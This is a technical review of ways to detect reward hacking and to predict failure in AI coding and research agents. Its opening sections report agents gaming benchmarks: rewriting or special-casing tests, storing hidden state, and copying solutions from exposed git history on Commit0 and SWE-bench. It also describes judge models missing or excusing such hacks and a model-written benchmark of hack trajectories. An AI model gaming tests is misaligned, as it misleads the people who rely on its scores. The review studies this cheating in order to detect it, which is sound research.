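Zhong and colleagues tried Hodoscope on three sets of coding runs. One set used ImpossibleBench, a collection of coding tasks designed so that an agent can pass only by cheating. They compared 26,375 actions that GPT-5 took on these tasks with 6,966 that it took on the original, solvable versions. The map showed separate clusters for rewriting the tests, adding special cases to satisfy them, and storing hidden state to produce the expected results. Reading 12 actions was enough to find all of these strategies. However, two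 of the three researchers had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they had a good idea of what cheating would look like.

The comparison on Commit0 found something new. This benchmark removes code from software libraries and asks agents to write it again, but it had left the version history in place, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. Among 15 models, MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of actions that searched the history. Such actions made up 163 of its 940. After Zhong and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers removed the history and tested five affected models again:

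| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

These scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were 16 tasks and that four of the models each solved two fewer. A drop that small could be due to chance, given how much results vary between runs. MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer tasks and its running time nearly quadrupled, which fits the explanation that it had been copying.

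The last case involved iQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers had tested it on SWE-bench with outdated containers that exposed the later fixes in their version histories. Only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions used git log, the command that lists a project's past changes, but they formed a visible cluster when compared with 7,853 actions by four other models. Zhong and colleagues also showed one of these actions to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether it was suspicious. Claude called it "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they described the exploit.

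### How much reading it saves

To measure the saving, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules that identify clear cases of cheating, such as editing a test file. They then counted how many actions a reader would go through before finding the first such case, and averaged the results over ten random subsamples.

| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope's list | 1 | 4 | 3 |
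| The same, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| The same, without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN fitted to the other groups | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Finding cheating with Hodoscope meant reading 6 to 23 times fewer actions than reading in random order. On Commit0 this saved only five actions, because cheating was so common that someone reading in random order would soon find it too. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the rules matched 1.1% of the actions. On the other two benchmarks, starting with the densest parts of the suspect group's own map worked nearly as well.

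Zhong and colleagues used HDBSCAN to find actions that didn't fit the other groups' clusters. It did worse, even though they used the labels to choose the best minimum cluster size for each data set. This method can't distinguish a one-off oddity from an unusual action that one group keeps repeating, and that repetition makes the cheating visible on a density map.

These counts assume that the reader recognises cheating on sight. Someone who thinks git log is routine, as Claude did, would miss the first hit. Most of the list is also harmless or ambiguous, since the first 20 entries contained an average of 5.6 confirmed cases on Commit0 and 1.2 and 1.3 on the other two sets.

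Processing the 11,855 actions in the iQuest comparison cost about $35, nearly all of it for the summaries. Older and weaker models for the summaries and embeddings worked about as well, with the first confirmed case at positions 2, 2 and 4.

A behaviour that is equally common in every group produces no density difference, and one that occurs in a single run may be too rare to form a cluster. The map can also produce false positives because it counts actions rather than runs. One run that calls git log fifty times could create a red region, so the user should count how many runs in each group contain the behaviour before drawing a conclusion.

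### Letting a judge compare trajectories

A language model can also compare runs. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether a judge model detects more reward hacking when it sees several trajectories at once. In reward hacking, an agent exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task.

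The TRACE benchmark contains 517 trajectories, of which 249 are benign. The others cover 54 kinds of reward hack, from deleting a failing test to copying a solution found online. Claude Opus 4.5 invented all the conversations, including the tool results. Three software engineers then checked them and rejected about a fifth.

The judge received either one trajectory or a cluster of five or ten. In the clusters, 25%, 50% or 90% of the trajectories were benign. The judge had to compare the trajectories, decide whether each one contained a hack, and describe any hack in its own words. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% on single trajectories and 63% in clusters. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most, by 34 percentage points from single trajectories to clusters of ten. On single trajectories, everything Claude Opus 4.5 flagged was a real hack, but it missed most of the hacks.

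The detection rate is a macro F1 score, although Deshpande and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of hacks found. For each of the two classes, hack and benign, F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's decisions for that class that were right) with recall (the share of runs in that class that the judge identified). The macro score is the average of the two F1 scores. On the full set of 517, tossing a coin would score about 50%, and calling everything benign would score about 33%. So 45% is very poor, and 63% is better but still far from reliable.

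Deshpande and colleagues report how cluster size and mix affected a second measure, the match rate, which scores whether the judge described the right kind of hack. The match rate rose by roughly 35% when the cluster grew from one trajectory to five, and much less from five to ten. It also rose with the share of benign trajectories and was highest when 90% of the cluster was benign. A judge that compares runs of the same task would therefore have the most trouble when most of them contain hacks. Adding benign runs from a reference group should help, though the experiment didn't test this with real runs.

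Part of the gain may be unrelated to comparison. The published prompt instructs the judge to find the outliers among multiple trajectories, which makes little sense for a single trajectory. This wording may also encourage a cautious judge to flag more in a cluster, and a judge that almost never flags anything, like Claude here, would improve just by flagging more. Each trajectory also has its own invented scenario, so the clusters apparently mixed different tasks, and the result provides little evidence of how well a judge would compare ten attempts at the same task.

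Comparison also helped more with some hacks than with others. Judges usually recognised mechanical hacks, such as changes to tests, but had match rates of only 0 to 40% for hacks that depend on the purpose of the task, such as padding code with comments to make it look better. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the conversation had accepted the work.

### Naming the clusters

Clusters and red regions have no labels, so someone has to read examples, work out what they have in common and decide whether it is acceptable. It is safer to record the action first ("reads the version history") and judge it afterwards, because the same action may be cheating on one benchmark and normal work on another.

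A language model can read the runs, but it may rate them too generously. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied models that solved maths and coding problems in writing, without tools. Each prompt contained a disguised hint that gave away the answer. A model could use the hint and still write a plausible solution, so reading the text often wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

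For each response, Wang and colleagues calculated how the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. They compressed the result into 1,024 numbers and used k-means to sort the responses into two clusters. GPT-5.3, which stood in for a human expert, read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster without being told about the hint. Every response in the cluster that looked cleaner was then labelled "non-hacking".

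The cluster names could be checked by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one. If the answer stayed correct, the response was clean, and if it became wrong, the model had relied on the hint. On the coding problems, GPT-5.3 judged 94% to 100% of the examples from the "non-hacking" cluster to be honest, but the test found that only 55% to 59% of the cluster's responses were clean. Part of the gap may be because the judge read only the most central examples, which could be cleaner than the rest. On the maths problems, the judge's estimates ranged from 7 points too low to 8 points too high.

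In every case, the judge still correctly picked the cleaner cluster. Its readings were accurate enough to decide which cluster deserved more suspicion, but not to estimate how many bad runs each contained. Even a perfect reader would be limited by the number of runs sampled. If 16 randomly chosen runs from a cluster are all clean, up to 17% of the cluster could still be bad, at 95% confidence.

The method also got worse once more than 90% of the responses relied on the hint, because k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size. Asking for two clusters doesn't guarantee that one will consist of the honest responses.

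Where possible, the analyst should test a cluster's name by changing the environment, as Wang and colleagues did with the hint. Removing the version history from Commit0 had the same purpose. If an agent's score drops sharply without the suspected shortcut, the name is probably right.

Once a cluster has a name, its examples can be added to the instructions of a judge that checks later runs. Zhong and colleagues gave four judges six examples of cheating picked from Hodoscope's map of ImpossibleBench. AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.679 to 0.712 for GPT-4.1. It barely changed for GPT-5.4-nano, and it fell from 0.967 to 0.926 for GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest judge. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of cheating runs without the examples and 58% with them. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the examples focused it too narrowly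 on those tricks. Given these mixed results, it is worth testing a judge with and without examples.

### When the scaffolds differ

A different scaffold is one of the most common innocent reasons for two groups of runs to differ. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 64,380 SWE-bench runs from 126 combinations of a model and a scaffold (the paper calls scaffolds "frameworks"). Three of the models ran in six to eight scaffolds each, so differences between one of these models' runs could not come from the model. The paper measured features such as the share of actions that explored, edited or tested code. The scaffold accounted for a median of 78% of the variation in these features for Claude 4 Sonnet, 56% for GPT-4o and 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The differences remained in comparisons of runs on the same tasks.

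A density map of two groups with different scaffolds would therefore have many red regions that reflect only the tools and instructions each agent had. An agent with a built-in code search will explore differently from one with only a command line. Hodoscope's summaries can hide differences in how commands are worded, but the agents will still behave differently if one scaffold tells the agent to run the tests after every edit and the other doesn't.

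The analyst also cannot assume that a difference that was a good or bad sign in one scaffold means the same in another. For each combination with enough successes and failures, Ma and colleagues checked whether runs with higher error rates were more or less likely to succeed. Successful runs tended to have lower error rates in 47 combinations and higher ones in 48. Testing after an edit was associated with success in 50 combinations and with failure in 33. Run length was a much more consistent sign, with shorter runs associated with success in 111 combinations and with failure in only 4.

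Ma and colleagues suggest that errors may be a sign of trouble in a scaffold built for long exploration but normal in one that edits and tests in quick cycles. Their data can't confirm this for error rates, because the scaffold explained 36% of the variation in the link between errors and success, while randomly shuffled scaffold names explained 33% on average across the features they tested. The combinations also solved different tasks, so task difficulty could explain some of the reversals.

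The simplest precaution is to use the same scaffold for both groups. If the two models are available only in different scaffolds, running a third model in both can show how much the scaffold alone affects behaviour. If a difference between the two groups also appears when the third model switches scaffolds, it probably comes from the scaffold.

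## How well disagreement between runs predicts failure

Agents can succeed at a task even when their runs disagree, so measuring how often disagreement and failure coincide requires labeled outcomes. Mehta made this comparison for questions about Wikipedia articles, Yagubyan for office tasks such as scheduling and email, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, for web research that can take dozens of steps. In all three studies, agents failed more often on tasks where their runs disagreed. The size of the difference depends on the model, and part of the link has simpler explanations, mainly the difficulty of the tasks.

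### Varied paths and wrong answers

Mehta ran each model ten times on each HotpotQA question, for 8,000 runs in total, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. Mehta then compared tasks on which a model followed at most two distinct action sequences with tasks on which it followed four or more.

| Model | Accuracy, at most 2 sequences | Accuracy, 4 or more | Tasks in each group |
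|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 122 and 66 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 141 and 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 155 and 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 61 and 104 |

The gap ranges from 18 to 45 points. It is smallest for Llama, which followed four or more sequences on over half of the questions and still got most of those right. The number of sequences also rises with the number of steps (rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.74), so some of the gap may come from longer runs rather than disagreement.

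Mehta also used disagreement to predict whether the majority answer to a question was wrong. The best measure was the entropy of the answers for three models and the number of action sequences for Gemini. AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.78. Mehta reports precision and recall as percentages, which correspond to the following counts out of 200 tasks:

| Model | AUROC | Wrong majority answers | Tasks flagged | Failures among them | Failures expected from flagging at random |
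|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.775 | 57 | 43 | 31 (72%) | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.714 | 44 | 49 | 22 (45%) | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 0.688 | 39 | 62 | 22 (35%) | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.619 | 33 | 88 | 21 (24%) | 15 |

The flags are clearly worth having for Gemini, but less clearly for Claude. Of Claude's 88 flagged tasks, 21 were failures, a precision of 24%. The base error rate is 16.5%, so checking 88 tasks at random would have found about 15 failures. Finding the additional six requires running every task ten times. Mehta picked the measure for each model after seeing which worked best, so new tasks would probably give somewhat lower figures.

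Disagreement between runs is less useful for predicting failure when an agent's runs rarely disagree. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) reports this for single tool calls, sampled five times each. The more unanimous the samples were, the closer the AUROC of self-consistency came to chance, with a correlation of −0.96. The method may therefore become less useful as agents become more consistent, even if they still make mistakes.

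Mehta repeated part of the experiment on 50 SWE-bench tasks, and the four models kept the same order from most to least consistent. But Mehta has success rates for only ten of those tasks, so the evidence that disagreement predicts failure comes almost entirely from HotpotQA.

### Filtering works better than voting

In selective prediction, a system answers only if a confidence score reaches some threshold and otherwise abstains. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's work of 1970 on the "reject option", which weighs the cost of an error against the cost of giving no answer. Mehta uses the agreement score s(x) as the confidence score. If the threshold is τ, coverage is the share of tasks with s(x) ≥ τ, and the selective risk is the error rate on those tasks:

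R(τ) = (wrong answers where s(x) ≥ τ) / (tasks where s(x) ≥ τ).

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that accuracy on the answered questions doesn't account for coverage, the share of questions the agent answers. An agent that answers only one easy question in a hundred can be 100% accurate.

Mehta compared majority voting over three runs with a filter that answers only when all three agree:

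| Model | One run | Majority of three | Only if all three agree | Coverage of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting barely helps, even with ten runs. It adds 4.4 points for Llama and 2.0 for Claude, while Gemini loses 0.4. Mehta's explanation is that an early wrong search commits the agent to a wrong path, and many runs make the same wrong search, so the vote picks their shared mistake. The filter removes only mistakes that runs don't share, so it can't help on tasks where the agent is consistently wrong.

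The filter also withholds many correct answers. In 1,000 tasks, single runs of GPT-5 give about 796 right answers and 204 wrong ones. With the filter, GPT-5 gives 486 right answers and 66 wrong ones and abstains on the other 448 tasks, so it gives 138 fewer wrong answers but also 310 fewer right ones. The ratio is better for Llama, which gives about 195 fewer wrong answers and 267 fewer right ones. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on what happens to the withheld tasks, because the correct answers aren't lost if a person or a stronger agent takes those tasks over. The three runs cost Mehta $0.03 to $0.15 per question.

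Requiring more runs to agree continues the trade. GPT-5 reaches 90.2% when all five of five runs must agree, at 48.1% coverage.

Gemini gains almost nothing from the filter, even though it had the highest AUROC. The AUROC is based on the number of different action sequences, whereas the filter compares answers. Gemini followed at most two sequences on 61% of the tasks, and its accuracy on those was 86.5%, close to what the filter achieved for the other models. Apparently Gemini often reached the same wrong answer by different routes. Mehta instead attributes the small gain to the number of tasks on which Gemini was consistent and wrong, relative to those on which its runs varied but were right. But by Mehta's count, these made up 9% and 14% of Gemini's tasks, compared with 9% and 7.5% of GPT-5's, so the same reasoning would predict a worse result for GPT-5. Filtering on sequences looks like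 the better choice for Gemini, though it would require more than three runs and testing on new tasks.

### How much of it is difficulty?

A task's difficulty could cause both disagreement between runs and failure. If so, repeating the task would use a lot of extra compute and mostly show that the task is hard.

To check this, Mehta defined a task's difficulty as the average accuracy of all four models on it, then compared consistent and inconsistent tasks of similar difficulty. The table shows the accuracy gap in points. The last column shows the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy after accounting for difficulty (the partial correlation). A negative value means tasks with more sequences tended to fail more often.

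| Model | Easy (132 tasks) | Medium (32) | Hard (36) | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.5 | +34.3 | −4.2 | −0.49 |
| GPT-5 | +6.8 | +15.0 | +8.9 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +11.2 | +6.7 | −5.6 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.5 | +6.4 | −5.8 | 0.01 |

The link disappears for Claude. Mehta attributes this to a ceiling effect, because Claude was consistent and correct on 68% of the tasks, which leaves little variation to explain. That may be part of the reason, but GPT-5 was consistent and correct on 62% and still showed a small correlation.

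The correlations for GPT-5 and Llama are weak too. The number of sequences explains about 2.5% of the variation in accuracy that remains after controlling for difficulty, compared with 24% for Gemini. Mehta didn't correct their p-values (0.025 and 0.028) for testing four models. With the Holm correction, only Gemini's p-value stays below 0.05. The evidence for the abstract's claim that the gap survives controls for difficulty is therefore strong only for Gemini.

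However, the control may be too strict. A quarter of each difficulty score comes from the accuracy of the model under study, so adjusting for difficulty removes some of what the test is supposed to detect. Using the average accuracy of the other three models would avoid this.

The confound with task difficulty does little harm when choosing which tasks to check, but it is a serious problem when finding which run went wrong. Someone choosing tasks without labels can't calculate difficulty, so a score that finds hard tasks is useful whatever the reason. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem for individual runs with two Django tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the content of the runs and gives each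 one the failure rate of its task, 0.1 or 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.50 among the ten runs of either task, because those runs all have the same score.

This happens at full scale as well. Across 80,036 runs of a coding agent, the same kind of predictor had an AUROC of 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks. An overall, or pooled, AUROC is a weighted average,

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross,

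where A_within compares failed and successful runs of the same model on the same task, A_cross makes all the other comparisons, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same model and task. In one SWE-bench data set with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, w was 0.00068. Going from a coin toss to perfect detection of bad runs within each task would raise the pooled figure by 0.0003, if nothing else changed.

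An agreement score is also one number per task, so it can't distinguish between runs of the same task. A study that pools runs from many tasks needs to report how well its score predicts failure within each task before anyone uses the score to pick out runs.

### Tool sequences and a rubric that requires tools

Yagubyan's result looks stronger than Mehta's. Yagubyan used 1,140 runs, covering six models and 19 tasks, to calculate the tool-sequence similarity for each model-task pair, and split the pairs at a similarity of 0.90. Above that value, 90.2% of the runs were correct, and below it, 61.2% were. The correlation between similarity and correctness was 0.32, so similarity accounts for about 10% of the variation in correctness.

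Some of this link comes from the scoring. A run passes only if it calls every required tool, its main arguments match expected patterns and its final response contains the expected output. For example, one task asks the agent to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting has moved, and the rubric requires a contact lookup and a sent email. If five of ten runs skip the lookup and send the email straight away, the similarity drops to 0.72. Those five runs also fail, even if their emails went to the right address, so the missing lookup lowers both the similarity and the pass rate.

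The rubric doesn't guarantee a correlation between similarity and score. An agent that skips the lookup in all ten runs has a similarity of 1 and a score of 0%, which weakens the correlation. To find out how much of the correlation comes from the rubric, someone could score the same runs only on whether the right message reached the right person. Yagubyan has published the runs, so this wouldn't require new ones.

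Difficulty is a problem here too, because Yagubyan doesn't control for it when relating similarity to correctness. Runs on deliberately vague tasks were less similar (0.79, compared with 0.89 for the other tasks), as were runs by one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B (0.71). The sample is also smaller than 1,140 runs suggests, because the runs cover 114 combinations that use the same 19 tasks six times each. Yagubyan's p-values are consistent with a calculation that used only about 75 combinations.

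Yagubyan found no significant link between argument consistency and correctness (r = 0.12) and calls variation in arguments "benign". It often will be, as when runs differ by a capital letter in a contact search. But with 75 to 114 combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3, and 0.3 is roughly what Yagubyan found for tool sequences. The rubric also misses some argument errors, so they can't show up in the correlation as failures. For example, the message to Alice should say that the meeting has moved to 3pm tomorrow, but the rubric only checks its text for "3pm", so a message with the wrong day would pass.

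Yagubyan also writes that a run whose tool sequence deviates from a reference is nearly three times as likely to fail. However, the reported comparisons are between combinations of model and task, so they show that combinations with more varied runs fail more often, but not that the deviating run is the one that fails.

### Asking the agent how sure it is

An agent can also state its confidence, which takes one run instead of three or ten. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on 646 questions from three benchmarks. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh, ask for facts that are hard to find on the web. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions from many fields. Five open-weight models attempted each question eight times with tools for searching the web and reading pages, and a language model judged the answers. The agent gave a confidence from 0 to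 100 at every step.

The confidence at the last step separated failures from successes with a mean AUROC of 0.85. For two of the models, Qwen3.5-122B and GLM-4.7, Li and colleagues also calculated ten consistency measures from the eight runs. Averaged over these two models, the AUROCs include:

| Measure | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence at the last step | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
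| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Degree-based uncertainty | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Standard semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Degree-based uncertainty treats the answers as a network and measures how similar they are in meaning. Discrete semantic entropy did much better than the standard version, even though it doesn't use the model's probabilities. The two better consistency measures did well by Mehta's standards. Stated confidence did better than both on the two search benchmarks, with an eighth as many runs, but did worse on HLE.

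Mehta found almost the opposite, with agreement between runs predicting failure better than stated confidence did. On 100 of the HotpotQA questions, with five runs each, agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 for Claude, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama, compared with 0.52, 0.55 and 0.48 for stated confidence. Combining the two brought no improvement over agreement alone.

Chance doesn't explain the contradiction. With about 20 failures among 100 questions, an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.14, so the true values could be as high as about 0.66 but are very unlikely to reach 0.85.

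The studies also differed in how they asked. Mehta requested a rating separately after each run, while Li and colleagues had the agent report its confidence as part of each tool call. When Li and colleagues also tried a separate request, with one model on the two search benchmarks, the AUROC still rose sharply at the end. The separate request is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the different results, although the wording could still matter.

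The difference in tasks is a more plausible explanation. Mehta's agent chose among ten paragraphs, needed four or five steps and was usually right. On BrowseComp, the average run took 32 steps and 32% of the runs succeeded. An agent that has searched for 30 steps without finding a page that fits all the clues has good reason to report low confidence. It has less reason to do so if it has read a biography of someone else with the same name, because that page seems to answer the question. Neither study tested this explanation, and they had no models in common, so the models could also be responsible.

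Other studies suggest that both tasks and models matter. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) used the same prompts for five models on a function-calling benchmark and three kinds of customer service tasks. One prompt asked the model whether its run had succeeded, and the probability of the answer "True" served as the model's confidence. The AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on function calling and 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks. MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.5-9B each solved 74% of the airline tasks, yet the AUROC was 0.66 for MiniMax-M3 and 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B. Each model failed only 13 of the 50 airline tasks, so some of that difference is noise, but nobody has explained the rest.

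Bouchard and Chauhan found that consistency and self-assessment predicted failure about equally well overall. They took the best measure of each type for every model and benchmark, which inflates both scores, and averaged the results. The averages were 0.705 for comparing the types of actions across runs, 0.691 for self-assessment, 0.686 for having a judge model decide whether two runs reached the same outcome, and 0.603 for comparing final messages. *GraphACM* (2026), which used ten runs per task in household, app and shopping simulations, reports 0.769 for stated confidence and 0.729 for the best existing consistency measure. Its own measure, based on a graph of the agent's actions, reached 0.811.

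So neither Mehta's near-chance result for stated confidence nor an AUROC of 0.85 is typical. The rating takes only one extra request, so it makes sense to collect it along with the repeated runs and check both against any available labels.

### Does early divergence give a warning?

An operator who could recognise bad runs early could stop them and avoid paying for the rest. Yagubyan recommends comparing the first two tool calls of each run with a reference, because 60% of the first differences between runs occurred there. But runs averaged only 1.9 calls on easy tasks and 3.0 on hard ones, so the first two calls are most of a run and differences have few other places to start. Yagubyan also didn't test whether runs that diverge early fail more often.

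Mehta tested something close to this, with poor results. Agreement between runs at step 2 predicted a wrong majority answer with an AUROC of 0.60 for Claude, 0.58 for Gemini, 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Llama. Llama's accuracy was 71.7% on the half of the questions where its runs had split by step 2, compared with 85.8% where they split later. Used as a yes-or-no warning, an early split corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.6. In Bouchard and Chauhan's customer-service tasks, agreement on the first action was also typically near chance at predicting failure, because agents usually start by sending the customer a message.

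Li and colleagues looked for warnings of failure within a single run, using the agent's stated confidence and several measures of token probability. Halfway through the run, none of these signals had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. An operator couldn't act on these figures directly, because the halfway point of a run isn't known until the run ends.

Their explanation is that agents change direction. One BrowseComp question asks for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize, and then combined the clues and found the right man. Its early confidence ratings of 70% and 65% were for a search it soon gave up. Agents switched direction at least once in 87% of BrowseComp runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Confidence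 barely correlated with the outcome before the last switch, but five steps after it, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. This pattern also appeared among questions of similar difficulty.

One weakness is that the main prompt asked how likely the next step was to find relevant information, not how likely the final answer was to be correct. Two other prompts asked about the final answer and gave the same pattern for the one model Li and colleagues tried. They didn't measure early disagreement between runs, so their result doesn't directly contradict Yagubyan's advice, but it is another reason to doubt that the first steps predict much about the outcome.

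Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on the early part of coding runs and tested them on runs of the same task. On one data set, the within-task AUROC was 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty. On another, with 67,074 runs, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50. They also replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget to test whether the predictions were useful. Stopping runs early helped only when the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which tasks to use the budget on worked better than stopping runs.

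Li and colleagues found more encouraging results on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, where stated confidence halfway through a run had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. Commands change files, so an agent can't abandon an approach as easily as it can abandon a search, and the agent switched approach in only half of the runs. On BrowseComp, a second model that read unfinished runs and looked for repeated failed searches had an AUROC of 0.68 at the halfway point, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence.

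Trained predictors can also wait until they are fairly sure before making a prediction. The predictor in *Divergent Paths* allowed 45% of runs on one benchmark to stop early and was right 84% of the time. On another benchmark, the figures were 37% and 90%. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed from the Start* that simple classifiers on a model's internal activations predict failure from the first round of interaction. After one round, though, the activations reflect little besides the task, so the classifiers may mostly be detecting hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early signals from internal activations were weak when they compared runs of the same task.

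Checking the first two calls still makes sense if the procedure prescribes them, for example when an agent must verify a customer's identity before doing anything else. This fixed check doesn't require other runs of the same task. For predicting failure, it is usually better to wait until the run has finished. Li and colleagues found in their experiments that restarting runs that ended with low confidence gave higher accuracy than interrupting runs midway, for a similar number of steps.

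## When agreement misleads

Agreement measures how concentrated an agent's behaviour is. An agent that knows how to do a task tends to do the same thing every time, but so does an agent that always misreads the task in the same way. If the newspaper agent always retrieves the namesake's biography, every run will produce the answer "York", giving an agreement score of 1.0 and an entropy of 0. This is a consistent-wrong task, meaning that the runs agree on a wrong answer.

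When an agent is usually wrong, extra runs make the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose the agent answers York with probability 0.8 and Leeds, the correct answer, with probability 0.2. A single run is wrong 80% of the time, and a majority vote is wrong 90% of the time with three runs, 94% with five and 99% with eleven. The extra runs improve the estimate of how often the agent says York, but they give no information about where the founder was born.

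Fixed misreadings also limit how much a filter based on agreement can improve accuracy. For example, an agent might know the answer on 70% of tasks, have a fixed misreading on 10%, and pick at random between a right and a wrong answer on the other 20%. A single run is then right 80% of the time. If the agent answers only when three runs agree, its accuracy on the tasks it answers is 85.3%, and with ten runs it is 87.5%. By then the filter has removed nearly all the guesses, and more runs can't raise the accuracy further because the remaining errors are misreadings.

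*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a design in which several runs vote on each small step of a job. It assumes that runs with different random seeds make independent errors and that runs which err rarely give the same wrong output, though it also analyses a relaxed version. Different seeds do give independent attempts at any one task. But if an agent always fails on a fifth of its tasks and never on the rest, five runs will all fail on 20% of tasks, compared with only 0.03% if it had a 20% chance of failing on each task.

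### Patches that fail every time

Coding agents come fairly close to the all-or-nothing case. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, ten from each of five Python projects, with five runs per model on each task. Mehta recorded how often a run submitted a patch and how often the patch passed the project's tests. If all five runs submit a patch and none passes, Mehta calls it a silent semantic failure, meaning that nothing crashes and the code looks complete but does the wrong thing.

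| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Silent failures (of 50 tasks) | Share of failed runs from those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

Every GPT-5 run finished, but on 19 tasks all five of its patches failed, so checking only whether runs finish would miss these failures. Gemini submitted the fewest patches but solved more tasks than GPT-5, and its failures were easier to notice. On one task, all five of its runs reread the same files until they hit the 250-step limit.

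In one of the silent failures, Claude and GPT-5 each misread the task the same way in all five runs. Astropy, an astronomy library, silently converted a certain kind of array when a user added it to a table, and the fix was to remove the conversion, a change of four lines. Claude decided to keep the conversion and add a warning. It spent 30 to 50 steps per run, and all five patches failed. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps per run.

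The definition doesn't require the five patches to be alike, so Mehta also compared their text. For silent failures, the average overlap between a model's patches for the same task was 0.18 to 0.39, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. Mehta concludes that the agents rebuild the same wrong fix. But two attempts at the same bug will usually edit the same part of the program, so patches from other tasks are a weak baseline. The average similarity over all of a model's tasks is more informative:

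| Model | Variation in number of steps | Similarity of commands | Similarity of patches, all tasks | Similarity of patches, silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 17.7% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 30.3% | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Gemini | 44.9% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Llama 4 | 58.1% | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

If the last two columns use the same measure, Claude was the only model whose patches were more alike than usual when it failed silently. Mehta also reports that silent-failure patches are far more alike than patches from tasks where only some runs submitted and none passed. Either way, similar patches are a poor sign of success.

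The table also shows that a model can be consistent in one layer of its trajectories and not in another. Claude had the steadiest number of steps but the least similar patches, and it solved the most tasks. Across all 200 model-task pairs, variation in the number of steps correlated only weakly (0.14) with differences in the commands, and not at all with differences in the patches.

Different models often failed on the same tasks. The reported overlap between GPT-5 and Llama 4 implies that they shared about 17 of GPT-5's 19 silent failures. They would share 12 or 13 by chance, because Llama 4 failed silently on two thirds of the tasks. On eight tasks, no model succeeded in any run. Mehta calls the shared failures "interpretation traps", where the obvious reading of the bug report points away from the real fix. However, tests that reject valid fixes would produce the same pattern, and Mehta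 acknowledges that the tests are an imperfect standard.

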